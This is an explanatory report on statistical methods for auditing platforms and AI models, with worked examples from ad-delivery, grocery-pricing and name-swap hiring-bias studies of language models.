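The test checks whether all the subgroup effects are zero. It divides each effect by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up, so effects with opposite signs can't cancel. In this example, both effects are three standard errors from zero, so the sum is 3² + 3² = 18 and the p-value is about 0.0001.

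Rejecting the joint hypothesis doesn't show which subgroup effects are real. In the audit of X, Morosini and colleagues found 26 significant effects among 252 combinations of persona, signal and content, when chance alone would produce about 13, so roughly half of the 26 could be accidents. Their joint tests are better evidence, but such tests can reject too easily when there are many effects and few accounts behind each one. This audit had about 15 accounts per persona and condition. Reshuffling the labels within each persona would be a useful check on whether the tests reject too easily.

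An auditor needs a fresh sample to confirm a particular subgroup effect. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) searched one part of its data for patterns in language models' failures and checked them on another part. When it shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, checking on the second part reduced the number of false reports. The fresh sample should be larger than the first estimate suggests, because the estimate of an effect that stands out among hundreds is probably inflated by chance.

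### When accounts disappear

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but attrition can undo this. Suppose an auditor runs 100 accounts in each group, and the platform suspends 20 treated accounts and 5 control accounts. Of the remaining accounts, 40 of the 80 treated (50 per cent) and 38 of the 95 controls (40 per cent) receive a certain ad. The treatment might have caused the ten-point gap, or the platform might have suspended the treated accounts that were least likely to get the ad.

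The auditor can calculate how much the missing accounts could change the result. If none of the 20 missing treated accounts would have received the ad and all 5 missing controls would have, the rates would be 40 per cent for treated accounts and 43 per cent for controls, a gap of −3 points. In the opposite case, they would be 60 and 38 per cent, a gap of +22 points. The experiment alone can't show where in that range the true gap lies, but it can show whether the treatment affected suspensions, because accounts were assigned at random.

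Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts but could deploy only 826, mostly because accounts failed X's verification at creation. The four groups of deployed accounts averaged 12.8 to 13.4 active days, with no significant differences. They argue that the earlier failures can't cause bias because accounts with the same persona and signal are interchangeable.

That argument holds only if the failures were unrelated to how X would later treat an account. Of the 280 accounts planned for each group, 219 survived in the baseline group and 191 in the group with a changed location. If only these two groups are compared, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, but a test across all four groups gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is weak evidence of a problem and a reason to be slightly more cautious about the location results.

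Missing outcomes cause the same problem. Opoku and Banahene limited answer length, which cut off a quarter of one model's answers to maths questions. That model's estimated advantage on published wording was 1.5 points, but the worst-case range was −24.5 to +25.8. When they reran the test with a longer limit, almost every answer finished and the estimate was 0.8 points.

### When the labels are wrong

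Auditors now often use a language model to decide whether each post is political or each video is an ad. A high accuracy rate doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug had a true effect of 1.0 on side effects, measured in log-odds:

| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
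| Misses more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors shrank the estimated effect, while errors that depended on the treatment distorted it more, even though they were rarer. Yang and Wang also had eight language models re-mark the essays from a randomized trial of a literacy programme. The estimated effect was 0.44 with human markers' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores.

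In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science and found that the best models they tested led to wrong conclusions on about 31 per cent of hypotheses. Newer models are more accurate, but the pattern of their errors still matters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models tended to label online comments as escalating when they addressed someone as "you", and that overall agreement with human labels didn't reveal this bias.

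The first precaution is to hide from the labeller which group each item came from. If the signal has no effect, a blind labeller's mistakes don't depend on the assignment, so the permutation test's false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent. If the effect is real, its estimated size can still be wrong, because one group may receive more of the content that the labeller gets wrong.

The second precaution is to check labels by hand in each group separately. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calculates that 139 checked labels are enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90 per cent to within 5 points. Estimating the difference in accuracy between two groups to within 5 points takes about 277 labels in each group. KInIT checked 113 TikTok videos and found that about 90 per cent were labelled with the correct type of ad, with errors spread evenly between the types.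 But it had at most 60 videos for each age group, so it could easily have missed a ten-point difference in accuracy between minors and adults.

A simple random sample is inefficient when the outcome is rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13 per cent of job postings have the relevant feature and the model misses 55 per cent of those, so a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 misses. The auditor can instead oversample cases where errors are likely and weight the results to match the full dataset.

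Human labels can also replace the model's labels altogether. Baumann and colleagues found that using just 100 human labels produced false positives about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections fixed the false positives but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Fixing the plan in advance

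These choices give an auditor room to reach whatever result they hope for. With the models and prompts they tested, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses that had no true effect. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations and recording every later departure from the plan. For an audit, the plan should cover the signal, the outcome, the test statistic, the sample size, the rule for lost accounts, the labelling model and its prompt, and the correction for multiple tests.

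Preregistration suits a feed audit because next month's posts don't exist yet. It is harder to rely on with a released chatbot, since an auditor can privately try hundreds of prompts and register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests committing to a plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In tests on two tasks with no true effect, set-ups that had produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in 73.9 and 72.7 per cent of cases. In the paper's own preregistered experiment, six of seven such set-ups produced no false result on the new model. This approach works well when the model is only a labelling tool, but if the model itself is being audited, the result applies to the new version, so fresh prompts may be a better safeguard.

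Researchers can still depart from a preregistered plan. Opoku and Banahene ran one study that their stopping rule had forbidden, after discovering that the previous study had a faulty design. Because they had registered the rule, they had to explain the departure, and readers can discount the extra study.

### What "nothing found" supports

A confidence interval is more useful than the word "insignificant". Suppose two groups have rates of 50.0 and 50.5 per cent. With 200 independent units in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +10 points, so the audit has ruled out very little. With 20,000 in each group, it runs from −0.5 to +1.5 points, which is good evidence that any effect is small.

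An equivalence test formalizes this. The auditor chooses in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 2 points, and concludes that the groups are equivalent if the whole 90 per cent interval lies between −2 and +2. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one against each limit. The larger audit passes because its interval runs from −0.3 to +1.3. If both true rates are 50 per cent, an auditor needs about 10,700 units per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 1,710 with a 5-point margin.

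Opoku and Banahene show how much a null result can depend on the decision rule. They found no clear advantage on published wording in any of the five models. To see what they could have missed, they added artificial advantages to their data. With 200 maths questions, the confidence interval alone detected a ten-point advantage about 95 per cent of the time. Their registered rule, which also required the advantage to be larger than rewording alone might explain, detected it in only 5 per cent of audits.

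A large sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. When Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained models on leaked questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on reworded versions that were not in the training data. An audit that compares the two would detect only the 6-point difference. For one model, the leak raised accuracy by 18 points, but the audit's estimate was negative. A planted effect like this is a positive control, and platform auditors can use one too. An auditor who finds that a sensitive signal has no effect on ads should show that the same set-up can detect an obvious effect, such as that of visiting car websites.

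Audits that look for violations often find none, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the true violation rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so an audit with no violations in 300 trials has a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent. A service that handles a million requests a day could still produce up to 10,000 violations a day within that bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials with no violations.

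The bound rises if the trials aren't independent or the labeller misses violations. If the 300 trials are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 81 independent trials and the bound is roughly 3.7 per cent. If the labeller also catches only 70 per cent of violations, the bound rises to about 5.3 per cent. It applies only to the kind of inputs the auditor sampled, so a system that produced no violations in 300 ordinary conversations may still produce them every time for a user who knows which prompts cause them.

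## What have audits found about who sees which advertisement and who pays which price?

AdFisher could show that a gender setting changed the ads, but not whether the advertiser or Google had chosen the audience. An auditor who buys the ads can settle part of that question because they know exactly what they asked the platform to do.

Auditors usually buy two ads with the same budget, schedule and targeting that differ in one thing, such as the picture or the job on offer. The platform then sends them the report that every advertiser gets. On Facebook, this report breaks down an ad's impressions (the times it was shown) by age, gender and region. If women make up 60 per cent of the audience for one ad and 40 per cent for the other, the targeting can't explain the gap, because it was the same for both.

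Delivery skew occurs when the platform's choice of audience, rather than the advertiser's targeting, causes a difference in who sees an ad. Platforms have to choose because a typical budget covers only a fraction of the people an advertiser targets. They hold an auction for each slot and favour ads that they predict the user will click on, and either step can produce skew. Lambrecht and Tucker found in 2019 that a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women. They attributed this to other advertisers outbidding the careers ad for young women.

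Ali, Sapieżyński and colleagues published the best-known experiments of this type in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They bought job ads on Facebook with identical targeting and budgets. The audience for lumber job ads was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 per cent female. Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences in which white and Black users lived in different regions, and inferred race from the regions where Facebook reported showing the ads.

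The researchers also tested whether the skew depended on users' reactions. They made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image file. Facebook delivered the invisible pictures to nearly the same mix of men and women as the visible ones. Its software had evidently used the image file to choose the audience, since users had nothing to react to.

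### The same job at two companies

Skew alone doesn't prove discrimination. A platform that shows ads for lorry-driving jobs mainly to people with lorry licences will reach more men than women, and US law lets employers select for qualifications.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, separated qualifications from other causes of gender skew in ad delivery by pairing ads for similar jobs at companies whose workforces differ in gender makeup. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. The two jobs require much the same qualifications, so a platform that chose viewers by qualifications alone would show both ads to about the same proportion of women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to relatively more men. They found no skew on LinkedIn.

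The pairing also rules out some explanations that would affect both ads equally, such as women being more expensive to reach that week or fewer of them being online. But the design can't show why Facebook's system treated the ads differently. The system may have predicted that women would click more on Instacart's ad, or learned from data that reflected who already worked at each company. The LinkedIn result is evidence only against skews large enough for the experiment to detect.

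Imana, Korolova and Heidemann used the same approach on education ads in 2024. They paired for-profit college ads with public university ads and found that Meta, which owns Facebook, showed the for-profit college ads to relatively more Black users.

### The 2022 settlement with Meta

In June 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and retired a tool that looked for users resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to change how it delivers housing ads.

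Under the settlement, Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System in January 2023. It compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts the ad's bids to make the two groups more similar. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference by sex to 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of the housing ads covered, and the difference by estimated race to 10 per cent or less for 81.0 per cent. The settlement was due to run until June 2026.

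*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system from outside, using only what any advertiser can do. The system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people.

They also criticised the settlement's terms for measuring the make-up of an ad's audience but not its size. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible for a housing ad, and Meta shows it to 6,000 men and 4,000 women. Meta could remove the disparity by showing the ad to 2,000 fewer men, without showing it to any more women.

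### Separating the algorithm from the wording

When two ads differ in their wording, both the platform's software and its users can respond to the difference. An ordinary comparison of the two ads can't separate these responses. Adjusting for the audience afterwards doesn't help, because the choice of ad affects who sees it, and controlling for something the treatment affects introduces bias. Pal and Susarla proposed a way to measure the two responses separately and tried it in a campaign on Meta, which they reported in May 2026.

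Their solution is a third version of the ad, in which the algorithm receives the new wording but users don't:

| Arm | What users saw | What the metadata contained | Women's share of impressions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Generic ad | Nothing about women | 34.49% |
| 2 | The same generic ad | A fragment aimed at women | 36.56% |
| 3 | "Women applicants encouraged" | The same fragment | 35.86% |

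Let A be the generic ad and B the one aimed at women, and let S(A) and S(B) be the way the algorithm delivers each. Y(A, S(B)) is then the average outcome when users see the generic ad but the algorithm delivers it as if it were the other one. The effects are:

indirect effect = Y(A, S(B)) − Y(A, S(A)) = arm 2 − arm 1 = +2.07 points

direct effect = Y(B, S(B)) − Y(A, S(B)) = arm 3 − arm 2 = −0.68 points

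total effect = indirect effect + direct effect = arm 3 − arm 1 = +1.39 points

(Subtracting the shares in the table gives −0.70 and +1.37 for the last two. The published estimates differ slightly.)

The indirect effect is meant to isolate the algorithm's influence, and the direct effect is meant to isolate the influence of the visible wording. This interpretation assumes that assignment to the arms is random, that the arm affects the outcome only through the ad users see and how the algorithm delivers it, and that the algorithm behaves the same way in arms 2 and 3. An auditor can partly check the last assumption by comparing the audiences of those two arms.

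Pal and Susarla kept the budget, schedule, target audience and bid the same across the arms. They ran the ads only in Facebook's news feed, and each user saw the ad about once on average. Every arm received between 33,500 and 33,900 impressions.

They conclude that the algorithm accounts for about three-quarters of the movement, since 2.07 ÷ (2.07 + 0.68) is 75 per cent. But none of the three effects is statistically significant. Their standard errors are 1.84, 2.12 and 2.19 points, and the smallest p-value after correction is 0.48. The 95 per cent interval for the indirect effect runs from about −1.5 to +5.7 points, so the data are too imprecise to establish whether the algorithm moved the ad towards women at all. The campaign had 80 per cent power only for an indirect effect of about 5 points. Detecting a 2-point effect would take roughly six times as much data, or about six weeks instead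 of seven days.

Even a longer campaign would leave a problem with the direct effect. People read an ad after the platform has chosen to show it to them, so wording that only users respond to can change who is shown the ad only if their clicks feed back into the algorithm. With that feedback, the algorithm no longer behaves the same way in arms 2 and 3. Pal and Susarla acknowledge this and suspect that such feedback occurred. If it did, −0.68 doesn't measure the effect of the wording alone, and the split into quarters means little.

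The campaign also used only one creative per arm. If a few early clicks had pushed the algorithm towards women in arm 2, that skew would have persisted on every later day in that arm. Running several identical copies of each ad would show how much their audiences differ by chance. A parallel run with lower bids gave an indirect effect of −0.83 points and a direct effect of +4.08, both opposite in sign to the main run's estimates, but it had only about 1,600 impressions, too few to be evidence either way.

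The design is still useful. In a simulated auction built so that the wording had no effect, it correctly estimated a direct effect close to zero. The estimates from Meta are best treated as pilot results.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and low-cost Go plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

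OpenAI said at launch that it matches ads to the topic of a conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads (quoted in Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). The match can be loose. In an example from *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026), a user asked how to build muscle and was shown an ad for high-protein meal kits.

Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues published the first detailed audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. They created 91 synthetic accounts to represent users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. The accounts sent 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In October, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) returned to the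 question of who sees the ads. Three of the researchers wrote it for Brookings, an American think tank.

The main finding was that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. The odds of an ad fell by about 2 per cent for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so over a difference of $50,000 they fall by nearly two-thirds (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Overall, there were about three ads per hundred conversations, and a two-thirds drop from that rate would leave about one per hundred.

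The published account of the study doesn't establish that income was randomized. Communicate Online describes accounts built around neighbourhood characteristics, mentions no random assignment, and lists differences between the accounts' conversations as one possible explanation. An experiment that changed only the income signal and drew every account's prompts at random from the same pool would have ruled out that explanation. Until such an experiment exists, the income result is best read as a correlation, not evidence that OpenAI or its advertisers target poorer people.

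Race had no significant effect, but the researchers caution that their sample was too small to draw firm conclusions about it. The sample was limited mainly by the number of accounts, 91, regardless of how many conversations each account had.

An auditor could buy ads in ChatGPT, as Ali and colleagues did on Facebook, since anyone can place them. But OpenAI said at launch that it would give advertisers only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. Totals protect users' privacy, but they don't show whether an ad went mostly to women or to poorer neighbourhoods.

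The "context hints" that advertisers can attach to ChatGPT ads would suit the three-arm design very well. These are short descriptions of what the advertiser offers, who might want it and when. ChatGPT uses the hints to rank ads but doesn't display them, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so an auditor could change the algorithm's input while users see an identical ad. Zhang and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's system, but in tests on other ranking models, they found that adding hints moved an ad up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average. To find out whether a hint about "who" changes the audience in ChatGPT itself, an auditor would have to buy ads and run synthetic accounts to see which accounts receive them.

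### Same groceries, different prices

Price audits use a simpler comparison, because a seller that treats everyone alike should show them the same price for the same item at the same time. The largest recent one tested Instacart, an American grocery delivery app. In September 2025, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, recruited 437 volunteers for five tests. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes how the volunteers in each test opened the app at the same time, chose the same store, added the same items, took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

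Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) found that about 74 per cent of the items had between two and five different prices. At one store in Seattle, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for some shoppers and $4.89 for others, a difference of 23 per cent, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025). Whole baskets differed less in price because high and low item prices partly cancelled out. The same basket at a Safeway in the Seattle area cost about $114 for some volunteers and nearly $124 for others, according to KRGV, a Texas television station.

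Basket totals varied by 7 per cent on average, and the investigators estimated that this could cost a family up to $1,200 a year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*. That is 7 per cent of about $17,000, so the estimate applies to a family that spends this much on groceries and is charged the higher prices all year. If Instacart picked prices at random again for each item or each trip, most families would pay much closer to the average.

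Instacart replied that ten retail partners were running price tests, and that shops have long done the same in their physical stores. It told CBS (2025), "These tests are not dynamic pricing. Prices never change in real time." This doesn't contradict the audit, which compared prices across people at one moment rather than over time. On 22 December, less than two weeks after the story broke, Instacart said it was ending the tests (Fortune, 2025). According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart withdrew the technology that let retailers charge shoppers different prices for the same groceries.

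### Random prices and personal prices

The volunteers' screenshots show that people saw different prices, but not how Instacart decided who saw which. Instacart could have assigned prices at random to learn how much demand falls when the price rises, or it could have set them using what it knew about each customer, such as their income, phone or shopping history. Instacart has said that its tests were random and did not use personal characteristics.

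When a seller tests prices at random, some people pay more than others, but rich and poor shoppers have the same chance of getting the high price. Personal pricing can make one group pay more every time. A seller can also use a random test to learn which customers tolerate higher prices, then charge those customers more. According to Fortune, Instacart's programme was meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would pay.

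The investigators assigned nothing at random, so they couldn't tell random price tests from personal pricing. An auditor could do so with synthetic accounts. If identical accounts see different prices, the seller is probably testing at random. The auditor would then give a randomly chosen half of the accounts a sign of wealth, such as an expensive phone, and compare the two groups' average prices. For crackers that cost $3.99 half of the time and $4.89 the other half, 100 accounts per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of about 18 cents. A statistically significant difference would be evidence of personal pricing, even if the seller also runs random tests.

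Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, came close to this design on TikTok, although they studied the prices in ads and not what a customer pays at checkout. They used the price of a phone as a stand-in for income, since TikTok lets advertisers target users by it. In March and April 2026, they ran 24 accounts on 12 phones of three models:

| Phone | Price | Ads as a share of videos | Median advertised price | Median advertised discount |
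| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel 3a | $80 | 33.9% | $31.20 | 45% |
| Pixel 8 | $499 | 31.5% | $53.30 | 28.5% |
| Galaxy S26+ | $924 | 29.1% | $50.37 | 20% |

The cheapest phone received the most ads and the largest discounts. But the effect of phone price on the number of ads was not significant (p = 0.11), and Sabri and colleagues call it a weak and ambiguous signal. They report no significance test for the discounts. Each phone model had only eight accounts, so one campaign shown repeatedly to a few of them could shift a median substantially. The phones also differ in age and hardware, so an advertiser who avoided old phones for technical reasons could produce the same pattern. The larger discounts don't establish that prices were lower, because many of the discount ads gave no price.

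The accounts' behaviour mattered more. In a separate experiment with 32 accounts on the cheapest model, ads made up 25.7 per cent of videos for accounts that only scrolled, 30.8 per cent for those that also liked videos and 35.2 per cent for those that shared them. Both increases were significant, so an auditor comparing rich and poor users has to hold behaviour constant.

A seller can also make some customers pay more without changing any price. Sabri and colleagues recount that in 2012, the travel website Orbitz ranked expensive hotels higher for people using Apple computers. Two customers who looked up the same room could have seen the same price, so a test like the one on Instacart would have missed the difference in ranking. To detect it, an auditor has to compare which results each customer sees first.

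## Do chatbots and hiring models treat otherwise identical people differently?

A correspondence study is easier to run on a language model than on an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callback rates across many employers because sending one employer the same résumé under different names would have raised suspicion. A model that reads each version in a new session has no record of the other, so an auditor can change only the name on a résumé and get two scores from the same model.

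Suppose an auditor does this with eight résumés, sending each once as Emily's and once as Lakisha's, and asks for a score out of 100. These scores are invented:

| Résumé | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emily | 72 | 85 | 60 | 91 | 78 | 66 | 80 | 74 |
| Lakisha | 70 | 85 | 57 | 92 | 74 | 65 | 75 | 72 |
| Difference | +2 | 0 | +3 | −1 | +4 | +1 | +5 | +2 |

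Emily's average is two points higher. Pairing makes so small a gap visible even though the scores run from 57 to 92.

If the name has no effect, the differences come from randomness in the model's answers, and each could as easily have had the opposite sign. Seven differences are nonzero, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of signs. The observed total is +16, and only three combinations give a total of 16 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 3/128, or about 0.023. The two-sided p-value is about 0.047.

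For yes-or-no answers, the auditor can use McNemar's test. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. The 24,024 pairs of profiles were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is (953 − 443 − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443), or about 186, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level.

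Some of a model's answers change when the same prompt is rerun, so a changed answer after a name swap isn't enough to show bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of a clinical AI agent that changed its decision in 8.7 per cent of reruns, and in 17.9 per cent of those about controlled drugs. If swapping the name changed 15 per cent of decisions about controlled drugs, that would be no more than rerunning the same prompt does. To identify bias, the auditor has to check whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

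### Teaching jobs in Texas

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran the experiment on real job applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the real candidates. Women and minorities got the top rating somewhat more often, but these candidates might have been better qualified.

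The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random from three Texas universities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral read the job requirements, résumé and interview transcript, wrote a summary, and rated the candidate from 1 to 5.

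The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates moderately higher than white ones. Mistral's models showed smaller racial gaps. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the transcripts, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The newest of the eight models dates from March 2024, so these results describe older models, but few later audits have used such realistic applications.

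### Why newer audits disagree

Gao and colleagues tested models released up to April 2026. After GPT-3.5, none significantly favoured white names:

| Model | Gap in callbacks (percentage points) | Names favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 2.12 | White |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 3.01 | Black |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.61 | Black |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | Black |
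| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 | Black |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 0.14 | Neither (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training first reversed the old bias and then moved towards neutrality.

The evidence for that history is weak. It starts from a single model, GPT-3.5, which Gaebler and colleagues had found to favour women and minorities. The two teams may have used different versions, since providers can change a model without announcing it, but their tasks also differed a great deal. Gaebler's team gave the model a full application and asked for a summary before the rating, while Gao's team gave it a short profile and allowed a one-word reply. So a model's age can't fully explain the direction of its bias.

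The results also depend on what the auditor asks for. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1 to 3 per cent. The study appeared in November 2026 but included models as old as GPT-3.5. Its result is compatible with Gao's finding on gender, because a model could favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less.

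But Keita and colleagues also changed how the résumés described the candidate, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When they separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, the descriptions affected the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Much of the reported difference is therefore a response to the adjectives.

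The format of the question may also affect how models treat people. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models favoured minority claimants for charitable aid when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether format has a similar effect in other settings. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking.

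They found no such reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The callback gap was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that excluded gaps of much more than half a point. As a positive control, they added artificial disparities to the rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Their null result on yes-or-no hiring decisions is strong evidence about the average of these five models, but weaker evidence about any one of them.

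A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as the name. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher, so an auditor who always lists the white candidate first would create a false racial gap. When four identical résumés appeared together under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, and when asked, they usually described both kinds of request as bias tests. Vohra and Ravikiran had to vary the quality of the applications and balance the names across them to get an informative ranking.

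Prompt wording can also change results, but auditors can mistake other differences for its effect. Vohra and Ravikiran's reworded prompts at first seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but the two groups of names had been on different applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points. Wording did have an effect in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download. Some models favoured non-white candidates when the job advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalised them when it used language about cultural fit.

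### What else does a name signal?

The main objection to this evidence is that a name can suggest not only a person's race but also their class, age, region, and whether they were born abroad. If a model scores Lakisha below Emily, the gap may reflect perceived poverty. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of the actions that AI agents take, acknowledges that its Hispanic names can also suggest foreign birth.

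The gap remains despite the objection, since a real applicant called Lakisha would still get the lower score. But the objection limits what the auditor can conclude about the cause of the gap, and about the scores Black applicants called Emily would get.

The simplest way for auditors to separate a group effect from the quirks of a particular name is to use many names. Young and Matthews point out that the two can't be told apart with only one name per group. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 full names for each combination of race and gender, and Keita and colleagues used hundreds. This averages out the quirks of individual names, but not associations the names share. If most of a list's Black names suggest a poorer background than its white names, adding more names from the same list won't help. Some associations are easier to hold constant. Gao and colleagues, for example, gave both candidates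 in a pair the same age.

A second reply is to pretest the names on people. *FairFund-Bench* started with 533 full names that survey respondents had rated, of which 124 had complete ratings for race, gender, competence and hard work. It kept the 84 that gave a clear and consistent racial signal, then chose the five in each group closest to average on competence and hard work. This makes it harder to attribute a gap to one group's names sounding more capable. But discrimination may work through stereotypes about competence, in which case choosing names that don't evoke them could hide some of the effect that ordinary applicants face.

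The third reply is to state the trait outright. Young and Matthews did this in an audit of medical advice. They described patients in pain and gave each patient's race and sex either explicitly or through a name. Across 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, because the first study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

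Stating a person's race explicitly avoids the ambiguity of a name, but it may also prompt a more careful answer. It is also less realistic in hiring tests, because few job applicants state their race on a résumé.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared different ways of signalling a user's race in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled race through a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations or African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced significant racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the one supported by the majority of signals about a third of the time.

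The choice of name list mattered much less. Three lists with few names in common changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. Dialect produced the most unusual results, probably because using it changes the wording of the whole question. One model never identified dialect users as Black when asked to guess, but it still answered them differently from other users.

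Tonneau and colleagues also found that names are a weak signal of race. GPT-5.2 identified users with Black first names as Black between 9 and 36 per cent of the time, depending on the list, compared with 99 per cent when the prompt stated their race. In Gaebler's audit, models usually identified the intended race more than 90 per cent of the time, but Gaebler's team supplied full names and told the models to report a race, while Tonneau's supplied first names and offered "unknown" as an answer. Models can apparently guess race from a name when told to, but an auditor can't assume they do so while giving advice. A null result from a name swap may only mean that the model didn't pick up the signal, so it helps to report results for several signals separately.

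### Political criticism

An auditor can also keep the user the same and vary the subject of the question. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes such a test from July. The board, an expert body that reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven questions to ten commercial models as a user in Australia. It asked for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest, and varied the government or leader the request was about.

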